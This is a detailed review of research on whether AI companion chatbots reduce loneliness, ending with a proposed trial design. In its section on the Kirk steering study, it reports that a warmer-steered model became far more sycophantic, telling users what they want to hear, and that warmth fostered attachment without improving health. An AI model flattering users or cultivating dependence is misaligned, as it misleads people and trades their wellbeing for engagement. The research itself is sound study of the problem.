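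The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano note that participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but that both changes may have been happening in the population anyway.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on the four outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding attracted the most attention, but it does not come from a randomised comparison either. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, and a bereavement or an illness could cause both loneliness and heavy use. Only an experiment that assigned people to different amounts of use could separate these explanations. 404 Media mentions a year-long survey that found a similar pattern and has the same limitation.

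### Two longer studies with positive results

The longest study is a trial from China by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo, published in *Disability and Rehabilitation: Assistive Technology* and described by Hedrih (2025) in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Lu and Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students to use Replika or to receive the usual kinds of psychological support. The Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety, more resilience and more social confidence.

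The result is worth taking seriously. Lu and Guo chose very lonely people, the group a companion is supposed to help. The trial lasted five months, long enough for much of the novelty to fade. With 60 people in each group, a difference in final scores had to be at least about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant, unless the analysis adjusted for starting scores, so the benefit was probably not trivial.

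The comparison group had health education events and counselling in person and online, and the researchers encouraged teachers to talk to them more, but much of this help was optional. The Replika group followed a detailed plan in which they regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies. Some of the benefit may have come from having a plan, and scheduled diary entries or meetings with a counsellor might have helped in the same way. Hedrih adds that the students probably knew which group was the experimental one and may have answered accordingly.

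The students also seem to have still been using Replika at the follow-ups. The follow-ups therefore show that the difference between the groups lasted during use, which is more than any of the shorter trials found, but not that it would last after the students stopped using the app.

A six-week trial of the wellness app Flourish at several institutions also had positive but very small results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students used the app on an average of 3.5 days a week, although the researchers had asked for only two. Loneliness and sense of belonging changed more favourably in students with the app than in the comparison group. The researchers used an intention-to-treat analysis, which kept enthusiastic users from inflating the result.

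The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.03 on a standardised scale and −0.05 on the original scale, with an interval of about −0.09 to −0.01. This is a very small effect, although a standardised regression coefficient is not the same as Cohen's *d*. The *p*-value was 0.038 and the trial tested many other outcomes, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Attention, expectation and novelty could also have produced an effect this small if the comparison group had nothing similar to do.

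### The studies side by side

The table puts the results together. The three experiments by De Freitas's team have separate rows because they had different comparison groups.

| Study | People | Comparison | Length | Loneliness measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 analysed | A person, YouTube, doing nothing | 15 minutes | Three questions about the moment | Chatbot −6.8, person −7.1, YouTube −3.1, nothing +4.9 |
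| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | 1,381 | A formal assistant, a grammar and arithmetic bot | 15 minutes | Three questions about the moment | Companion −8.7, assistant −2.1, limited bot +0.5 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily use | 676 analysed | Daily questionnaire only | 7 days | The same questions, before and after sessions | −5.9 after each session, no sign of lasting change |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 analysed | Word games | 21 days | UCLA scale, 20 questions | No significant difference |
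| Li, Dunn and colleagues, as described by UBC | 296 | A fellow student, a one-sentence diary | 14 days | UCLA scale | Chatbot −2%, student −9%, diary −2% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Other versions of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Questionnaire | No significant difference between versions |
| Lu and Guo, as described by Hedrih | 120 | Health education and counselling | 5 months | Questionnaire | Lower with Replika at 1, 3 and 5 months |
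| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students at several institutions | A control group | 6 weeks | Questionnaire | Slightly lower with the app (−0.03, standardised) |

In the table, chatbots do best when researchers measured loneliness right after a conversation. When researchers gave the comparison group its own daily activity and measured loneliness in general, chatbots did no better than word games or a diary. The Chinese trial is the exception, and it differs from the others in too many ways to be sure why.

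One possible explanation is that its students had more room to improve. Petrova notes that the average student in the Canadian trial was rarely very lonely, which left little loneliness to relieve. But the students who texted each other in that trial did become less lonely, so some improvement was possible. Two or three weeks may also be too short for a bond with a chatbot to form. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that this takes about a week of regular use, so three weeks would be long enough to form a bond, though perhaps not for the bond to change anything else.

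Lu and Guo's Chinese students followed a plan that gave them specific things to do with Replika over several months, while Guingrich and Graziano's participants could say whatever they liked to it for ten minutes. The plan may be what helped the students most, in which case it might also work with another program, or without one.

According to UBC, Dunn suggests that AI companions might help people who are more isolated than university students, such as elderly adults. The trials in the table provide little evidence on this. The only one that selected people for severe loneliness selected them at a college, where classmates, teachers and counsellors were close by.

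## Does continued use show that a companion is helping?

Continued use is some evidence that a companion helps. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year is past the novelty, and people know their own lives and usually delete an app that gives them nothing. Most of the people who tried Replika in the word-game trial, for example, did not go back to it in the month afterwards. But people also keep doing things that they no longer enjoy or that do them no good.

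### Liking, wanting and benefiting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an activity, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a meal and goes back to the restaurant, but a heavy smoker may barely enjoy the twentieth cigarette of the day and still crave it. The distinction matters most in research on addiction to drugs and gambling, though it also applies to milder and more common cases, such as a person who scrolls through their phone without much pleasure instead of sleeping or seeing friends.

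Usage figures mostly reflect how much people want to use a companion, along with convenience and reminders, and don't measure whether they are better off. The four invented people below all began by using the same companion app equally often. The last column compares how lonely each is after a year with how lonely they would have been without the app.

| Person | Chats a week, month 1 | Chats a week, month 12 | What happened | Effect on loneliness |
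|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | Still enjoys it and feels less alone | 3 points better |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | Bored with it, but opens it out of habit | None |
| Carla | 20 | 35 | Lost her job and talks to it more | None |
| Dev | 20 | 0 | Used it to rehearse awkward conversations, then made friends | 5 points better |

Judged by usage figures alone, Carla would look like the company's greatest success, Dev would look like a failure, and Ana and Ben would look the same.

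Dev's case is plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A companion that was good at preparing people for such conversations might lose many of its users.

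### Steering a chatbot to be warmer or cooler

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on liking and wanting in chatbot users. The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Llama 3.1, but the researchers varied how strongly they steered it toward befriending people.

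They did this by steering, which changes the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. These numbers determine which words it produces next. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One was relationship-seeking, with jokes, talk of feelings and interest in the user, and the other was formal and detached. From these pairs they trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached ones more likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller amount first makes the effect stronger or weaker. The trial used five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

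The trial used a steered model rather than a simpler written instruction such as "be friendly" because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In a simulated test, users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial therefore could not easily switch conditions.

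Steering the chatbot to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. On a test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though these settings went slightly beyond those in the trial. The trial's comparison of warm and cool chatbots is therefore also a comparison of more and less flattering ones.

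The team also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### Liking fell and sadness at parting grew

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the warm settings (above 0) 11 points higher than the cool ones (below 0) in the first session, and 4 points higher by the twentieth.

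The gap narrowed because people tired of the warm chatbot but also grew to like the cool one. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. As with robots, habituation and mere exposure seem to have acted at the same time. A study that followed only the warm chatbot would have found a fall of about three points and missed the rise in ratings of the cool one.

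| Measure (0–100 unless stated) | Warm minus cool | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 on average | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, not significant | Difference stayed about the same |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit of the warm chatbot faded |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster with the warm chatbot |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster with the warm chatbot |
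| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured before and after |
| Social health, in standard deviations | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured before and after |

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, so the fact that nine in ten finished is weak evidence of how much they wanted to talk to the chatbot. To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm chatbot.

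Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On earlier Fridays they could expect to be back on Monday, so the question had in effect changed its meaning. The result shows that people minded losing the chatbot, and minded more if it had been warm, but it is weaker evidence that attachment grew steadily over the month.

The team also used a measure that did not rely on self-report. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered to let them say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time this took. In total, 44% accepted. After a single session, the odds were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28% of people. Politeness must therefore explain some goodbyes, but it does not explain why more people said goodbye after a month. The evidence that warmth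 mattered is mixed. A moderately warm chatbot received the most goodbyes, but the coldest one also received many, and on average the warm and cool versions did not differ significantly.

Excitement also fades and attachment also deepens in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that people in a healthy relationship come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed. This reply is reasonable, though ten minutes a day with a chatbot may be too little to compare with a marriage on any measure.

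Warmth had its strongest effects at a moderate setting of 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single interactions, and the warm chatbot's lead after a single interaction was nearly three times as large as it was a month later.

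### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide differences in how individuals change over time, so the team drew one trend line for each participant's liking and another for their sadness at parting, then grouped people by whether each line rose or fell.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45% |
| Fell | Fell | 18% |
| Rose | Fell | 14% |
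| Fell | Rose | 23% |

The 23% resemble Ben, the invented user who keeps opening an app that bores him. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a sign that dependency is forming. The warm chatbot produced one more case for every 23 people than the cool one. The published ratios imply that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% with a cool one. It appeared in about 27% of people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and 18% of those who discussed politics with a cool one.

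These differences are the useful part of the result because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. The 23% is a poor estimate of how many people become dependent. People were sorted by whether each line rose or fell, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real difficulty. Sadness also rose for most people in the last week, which would push many participants into the two groups with rising wanting. About a fifth of people showed the pattern even with a chatbot that tried to avoid a relationship.

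### Did a month of conversations improve anyone's health?

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. At the end, the warm and cool groups' emotional health scores differed by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05).

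Most null results in companion trials are uninformative because so few people took part, but this one rules out even a fairly small difference in emotional health between the warm and cool chatbots over four weeks. The warm chatbot was more engaging, left people in a better mood and made them sadder to leave, but it did not improve their emotional health any more than the cool one did. Judging the chatbots by engagement, mood or attachment would therefore have wrongly favoured the warm one.

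This comparison cannot show whether chatbots help in general, because both groups used one. People who had a single session provide a rough comparison group. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better among people who had debated policy with the chatbot for a month than in the single-session group. (The published interval, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centered on that estimate and probably contains a misprint.) People who had discussed their feelings for a month were no better off than the single-session group, with a difference of 0.01.

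That would mean arguing about politics did people more good than talking about their problems, which would be awkward for makers of companions. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study. People who sign up for four weeks of daily tasks may differ from people who sign up for one session, and a paid daily routine may be good for some of them whatever it contains. The comparison between topics within the month-long study is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to topics. Those assigned to personal topics had worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). This very small difference might mean that politics helped a little or that dwelling on problems harmed a little.

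The researchers gave a random half of participants a chatbot with memory, the kind of direct test that studies of personalised robots have lacked. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it, but memory did not make the conversations more engaging or improve participants' psychosocial health.

Llama 3.1 is an older model whose weights anyone can download, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as much smaller than the leading systems of the time. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the team could not do the same with a closed commercial product. A newer model might hold people's interest for longer or make them attached faster, but neither effect would be much evidence about their health. The participants were a cross-section of the public, and most had not chosen a companion for themselves.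 Before the trial, 8% had been using AI weekly for company or emotional support, and another 4% daily. Someone who seeks out a companion because they have nobody else might respond differently.

### A year of surveys with two answers

Researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys to study people who chose to use chatbots over a longer period. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. Dunn also worked on the trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student.

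*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four surveys taken four months apart. The 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and 979 of them answered all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included advice on life decisions as well as conversation and company.

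The study measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

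On both measures, therefore, lonelier people turn to chatbots, and this alone undermines engagement as evidence of benefit. If loneliness drives people to a product, rising use may mean that its users are having a bad year, as Carla was. The measures give different results on whether the chatbot then makes things worse.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science article, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use would be more likely to affect passing feelings of isolation. She may be right, but the same pattern could appear if chatbots had no effect, because a single question measures loneliness less accurately than a longer scale.

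To see how, suppose that everyone is exactly as lonely in the second survey as in the first, and that lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.3 between loneliness and use. The chatbot does nothing. A researcher predicts second-survey loneliness from chatbot use, adjusting for first-survey loneliness. If the questionnaire were perfect, the adjustment would work, and use would predict nothing. With an imperfect questionnaire, the first score captures only part of how lonely people are, and their chatbot use gives away some of the rest. The chatbot's false effect is then

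0.3 × √*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − 0.09 × *r*),

where *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For a single question with a reliability of 0.6, this gives 0.10. For a longer scale with a reliability of 0.9, it gives 0.03. A harmless chatbot would appear to make people lonelier on the short measure and have almost no effect on the long one.

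This example is much simpler than the real study, and an analysis that follows changes within each person is less prone to the problem. Still, it shows that the two answers need not reflect two kinds of loneliness. Something else in people's lives could also cause both changes. The researchers asked about events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, but they could not ask about everything that might go wrong in four months. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and advised against calling them a "spiral". Folk and Dunn describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

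### Character.AI users a year later

On Character.AI, people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors or personas they create, so its users are closer to the people companion companies want to reach. An earlier Stanford study of these users, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), linked seeking emotional support from companions to lower well-being among people with few social contacts. In a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and contacted them again about 12 months later, but only 439 answered the second time.

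Most of the missing people could not be contacted, because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who did not, and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, but the adjustment could account only for differences they had measured.

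Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, after a year of chatbot use. This difference is not evidence that anyone became less satisfied, because the first average includes everyone and the second only those who came back, who had started with lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues examined how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. After controlling for well-being at the start of the year and chatbot use at the end, none of these measures at the start had a significant direct link with well-being at the end. The estimates were between −0.03 and −0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use.

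The paper's main finding is an indirect link between early chatbot use and lower well-being a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (0.42), and those who did so a year later had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives about −0.03. The results for companionship and confiding were similar. The survey measured later use and later well-being at the same time, so unhappiness could have driven the use, even though the path seems to run from early use to later use to lower well-being.

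The researchers checked this by replacing end-of-year use with simulated values for times between the two surveys, made by blending people's answers from both. The link stayed negative but weakened as the blend gave more weight to the first survey. The blended values add no new measurement, so the check does little to settle which came first.

The same problem affects the researchers' preferred explanation, that chatbot use takes time away from other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After the analysis accounted for time with others, the link between chatbot use and well-being was not significant. The explanation is plausible, but the study measured in-person time only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. People with few friends nearby would also spend less time with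 others, use chatbots more and be less happy, without the chatbot causing any of it.

The study gives more useful evidence about who keeps using a companion. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped. People had nearly twice the odds of still using chatbots for each standard deviation increase in how intensively they had used them at the start. Using them mainly for companionship, or confiding in them, made no clear difference. The intensity score combined time spent with measures such as whether chatbots had become part of a daily routine, so continued use followed from habit at least as much as from any kind of help. The remaining users tended to be those with the strongest habits, so a company could not assume they were satisfied customers.

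Zhang and colleagues argue that time spent and frequency of use can show that a consumer product is successful without showing whether it displaces human contact. The associations they report are too small and uncertain to establish displacement, but their argument about measurement does not depend on them, because usage figures would look the same whether or not displacement happens.

### Taking AI away from people who already use it

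Surveys of established users cannot separate a chatbot's effects from differences in the sort of people who use it. Trials that give people a chatbot can, but they mostly study beginners, whose reactions include the novelty. A randomised withdrawal experiment avoids both problems by recruiting people who already use a product and randomly assigning some of them to stop. If the product was helping, those who stop should get worse. If it was a habit with no benefit, they should stay the same, and if it was doing harm, they should improve.

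The design also has a practical advantage. As more people take up AI, researchers will find it harder to recruit people who have never used it, and those who remain will be increasingly unusual.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran such an experiment with 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

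Asking the comparison group to give up AI for a day was a clever choice. Both groups signed up for the same kind of study and had the same monitoring software, so the comparison group was less likely to feel left out or guess what the researchers expected of it. It also kept using AI for almost the whole fortnight, as the experiment required.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. This group also reported interacting with more people in person and having more social support. The difference in daily time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the fortnight. Working time did not differ. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when people were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and broader well-being did not differ between the groups at any point.

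In about 8% of the answers, participants explained the change by saying they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Around 42% said their social interactions had improved, and another 42% reported little or no change. The researchers therefore suggest that AI displaces human contact even when nobody is using it for company.

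### How far to trust the withdrawal result

The effect is small and, with a *p*-value of 0.028, could plausibly be due to chance. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and many people expect a break from technology to be good for them, which could have influenced their answers. But if expectation alone explained the result, participants should also have reported better moods and greater well-being, and they did not.

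The follow-up gives more reason for doubt. People who had gone without AI for two weeks reported now using it much less than the comparison group did. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, however, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. The records vary so much that a real difference could have gone undetected. But if people overstated how much they had cut back, some may also have understated their loneliness.

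By the end of the fortnight, 86% of the two-week group were still answering, compared with 74% of the one-day group. More people usually drop out of the group with the harder task, and money is a likely reason that the opposite happened here. Those who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus if they kept to it, while the others earned $5.71. If the least lonely people were the ones who left the one-day comparison group, that group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for the missing answers, and they got similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who had left.

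Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% followed the rules completely. The others used some AI, which would normally shrink the measured effect. The extension could also miss other AI services used on a phone, so some lapses may have gone unrecorded.

The payment limits whom the result applies to, because the researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That excluded anyone who valued it more highly, presumably including people who depended on it for company. People who would refuse any sum to give up their companion could be those it helps most or those with the worst habit, and the experiment provides no evidence about either group.

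Most importantly, this was hardly an experiment on companionship. 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The study provides evidence that using AI for practical help can reduce people's contact with others. It cannot show what would happen to someone who had talked to the same companion every night for a year.

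The effect depended on how long people had been using ChatGPT, but not on how much time they spent on it each day. Compared with newer users, those who had held an account for longer became less lonely when they gave it up. This fits the idea that AI gradually replaces small exchanges with other people. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, such as how many colleagues they could turn to. The result also contradicts the common assumption that only heavy users need to worry.

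Withdrawing a companion is harder to study than withdrawing a writing assistant, mostly because people may grieve for the companion. Suppose that a companion has no long-run effect on its users' loneliness, but that they miss it when it goes. They become 4 points lonelier in the first week, are still 2 points lonelier after a month and are back to normal after three months. In an experiment that stopped after a week, the companion would appear to have a benefit of 4 points. The sadness in the Kirk trial, after only four weeks with a chatbot that participants had not chosen, suggests that the problem would be real. Researchers can deal with it as they would a novelty effect, by continuing to measure people until the reaction to the change has passed.

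## What would an adequate trial of an AI companion look like?

What counts as an adequate trial depends on the claim it tests. A 15-minute experiment can support the claim that an app comforts people while they talk to it, but no single session can show that it makes them less lonely in general. Sellers and journalists often use evidence for a small claim to support a larger one, so researchers should first decide which claim they need to test.

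| Claim | Compare the companion with | When to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People feel better while they use it | Another pleasant activity, ideally for the same people on other days | During and just after sessions, in the first week and again months later |
| People are less lonely after some weeks of use | An equally new activity that takes the same time, and usual care | Away from any session, at the end of those weeks |
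| It does people lasting good | The same two groups, plus a person or an ordinary pastime | Away from any session, after the novelty has faded and again after the companion has gone |

### Comfort for its own sake

Brief pleasure can be worth having even if it leads to nothing else. The argument is strongest in advanced dementia, where lasting improvement may be out of reach. If a resident spends fifteen minutes smiling at a robot seal, the pleasure was still worthwhile even if they forget it by supper. Care homes don't judge singalongs by questionnaires given five weeks later, and a home that judged the robot that way would be holding it to a stricter standard.

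Moyle and colleagues recommend PARO on roughly these terms. They write that it should not replace staff time but could fill the inevitable periods when staff are busy, or comfort a resident who would benefit.

The comfort still has to be real, and better than something cheaper would provide. It can also fade, as residents' pleasure in PARO did. The amount is limited too, since three 15-minute sessions a week take up less than 1% of a resident's waking hours.

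A crossover trial suits the claim that a companion gives momentary comfort. Each resident gets the companion on some afternoons and a toy, music or a visitor on others, in random order, and raters score films of the residents' faces. The researchers repeat the comparison some months later, when the companion is no longer new. This design fails if the effect of one afternoon carries over to the next, but anyone who claims only momentary comfort already assumes that it mostly doesn't.

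The argument is weaker for people who could be seeing friends instead. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee in November 2025 about patients whose one-sided attachments to AI tools had undermined their intention to see more people. A few patients can't show how common this is. But if a trial measures comfort in people who have other company available, it should also record how much time they spend with others. This matters less for people who would otherwise be alone.

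### Requirements for the larger claims

A claim about loneliness over weeks or months needs more than this. Each of the eight requirements below corrects a fault in earlier trials.

1. Give one group an equally new activity that takes the same time. A companion compared only with usual care gets the credit for attention and novelty. The activity should run on the same device with the same reminders, and the researchers should describe it as equally promising.
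2. Include a person or an ordinary pastime. A companion can do better than a dull app and still be a poor substitute for a phone call, which may be what a local service would otherwise pay for.
3. Measure the main outcome after the novelty has faded, and again after the companion has gone. Earlier measurements are needed too, to check that the effect has stopped falling. A benefit that disappears with the companion can still be worth paying for, as with a pair of spectacles, but the buyer should know that it depends on continued use.
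4. Keep outcome raters from knowing who received what. Since people usually rate their own loneliness, the trial needs at least one outcome that somebody else collects. An outside interviewer could ask whom each participant met that week.
5. Ask people what they expect as soon as they learn their group, in case hope explains a later difference.
6. Keep measuring people who quit. In their one-year survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use and kept their well-being scores in the analysis. They got consistent results without those people, but they could not do the same for the 63% who never answered again.
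7. Treat usage as a process measure. It shows whether people received the treatment, and it can explain a disappointing result, but it is not a benefit.
8. Record time with other people and signs of dependence as possible harms. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking, for example, whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. People who talked to it about personal matters relied on it more than people who talked about politics, by 7 points out of 100 in the first week and 10 in the fourth. A shorter trial would have missed some of that increase.

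### How many people?

The usual formula for comparing two groups is

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²**

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting. For an effect of 0.2, the formula gives about 393 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples that number to about 1,570.

Dropout and randomising by care home both increase the sample size needed. If researchers expect 20% of participants to drop out, they have to divide the sample size by 0.8. If they randomise whole care homes with 15 residents each and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.05, the usual correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.7.

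| People per group | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 393 | 1,570 |
| 20% drop out | 491 | 1,963 |
| Care homes of 15, everyone answers | 668 | 2,669 |
| Care homes of 15, 20% drop out | 835 | 3,336 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 56 care homes per group. The PARO trial had nine or ten per group. The intraclass correlation for its staff-rated agitation scores was 0.068, so the 138 residents with PARO provided about as much information as 71 independent participants. Even if staff had returned every form, the trial could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.47 or larger. The correlation was zero for mood and agitation scored from film. Staff at one home may share habits in filling in forms, which would make their residents look more alike than they are.

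Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers but doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. If bored users leave the trial, the bored ones among the extra recruits will leave too.

Researchers can also reduce the required sample by adjusting for each person's starting score, which multiplies it by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between first and last scores. With a correlation of 0.7, 393 people per group becomes about 200. A crossover trial of momentary comfort needs 2(1 − *r*) × 7.85 ÷ *d*² people in total, where *r* is now the correlation between one person's scores in the two conditions. If that is 0.5, about 196 people are enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2, a quarter of the 786 that two separate groups would need.

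The choice of *d* matters more than any of these adjustments. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people for their withdrawal experiment to detect an effect of at least 0.3, allowing for 20% dropout. The effect on loneliness was 0.10. Repeated measurements made their estimate more precise than the simple formula implies, but a single comparison of two groups would need more than 3,000 people to reliably detect an effect that small.

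It is better to plan a trial around the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision. If the standard deviation on a loneliness scale is 10 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 2 points, which seems a reasonable minimum for a product that people pay for every month. An effect of 0.1 might still matter for a free service with millions of users.

### A model trial

This design tests whether an AI companion has lasting benefits for lonely adults living at home. It has four groups of 500 people, enough to detect an effect size of 0.2 if 20% drop out.

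- The first group gets an AI companion that chats warmly and remembers earlier conversations.
- The second gets a chatbot that plays word and trivia games. It uses the same app, language model and reminders, but steers away from personal matters.
- The third texts another participant through the same app.
- The fourth gets usual care and a leaflet about local services.

The researchers ask the first three groups to spend 15 minutes a day on their activity. In the consent form, they describe all the activities with the same enthusiasm and don't say which one they favour. They don't promise anyone a companion later, since that would turn the usual-care group into a waiting-list group.

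In the spring of 2027, the team registers its plan publicly and runs a pilot with about 80 people to check whether the companion and the game raise similar expectations and take up similar amounts of time. If they don't, the team changes the game.

Recruitment runs from September 2027 to August 2028, with equal numbers each month, so that winter affects all four groups alike. The team recruits through doctors' surgeries, housing associations and libraries as well as online, because people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot study may be unusually keen on chatbots. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get their 625 participants. At that rate, the team would have to screen about 25,000 people to get 2,000, but it may need fewer because Zhao and colleagues had narrower entry rules.

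Participants must score at least 45 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, on two occasions a fortnight apart. The second score is the baseline, so some of the regression to the mean has happened by then. The team excludes people who already use a companion every week, because the novelty has worn off for them, and refers anyone in a suicidal crisis to urgent care.

| Week | What participants do |
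|---|---|
| −2 | Answer the first loneliness questionnaire |
| 0 | Answer it again, learn their group, and say how much they expect to benefit |
| 2, 6 and 12 | Report loneliness, mood, contact with other people and dependence |
| 26 | Answer the same questions for the main result, after which the app closes |
| 30 and 39 | Answer the same questions again |

Participants answer questions in the morning, before the app opens for the day, so that their scores don't just reflect a better mood after a recent chat. Outside interviewers ask about contact with other people at weeks 0, 26 and 39. The team pays people for answering questions and never for using the app, so someone who deletes the app in week 3 has the same reason to keep answering as an enthusiastic user.

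The last participant reaches week 26 in March 2029 and week 39 at the end of May. The 13 weeks after the app closes give people who miss their companion time to recover, so that researchers don't mistake grief for a loss of the app's benefits.

If a participant reports suicidal thoughts, a clinician calls them within a day and can take them off the app, but the team keeps tracking their outcomes. An independent committee reviews harms every three months. It closes the companion group if suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions are clearly more common there than under usual care (a *p*-value below 0.01). It can also act on its own judgement, since a few serious cases matter even before the difference between groups is statistically significant.

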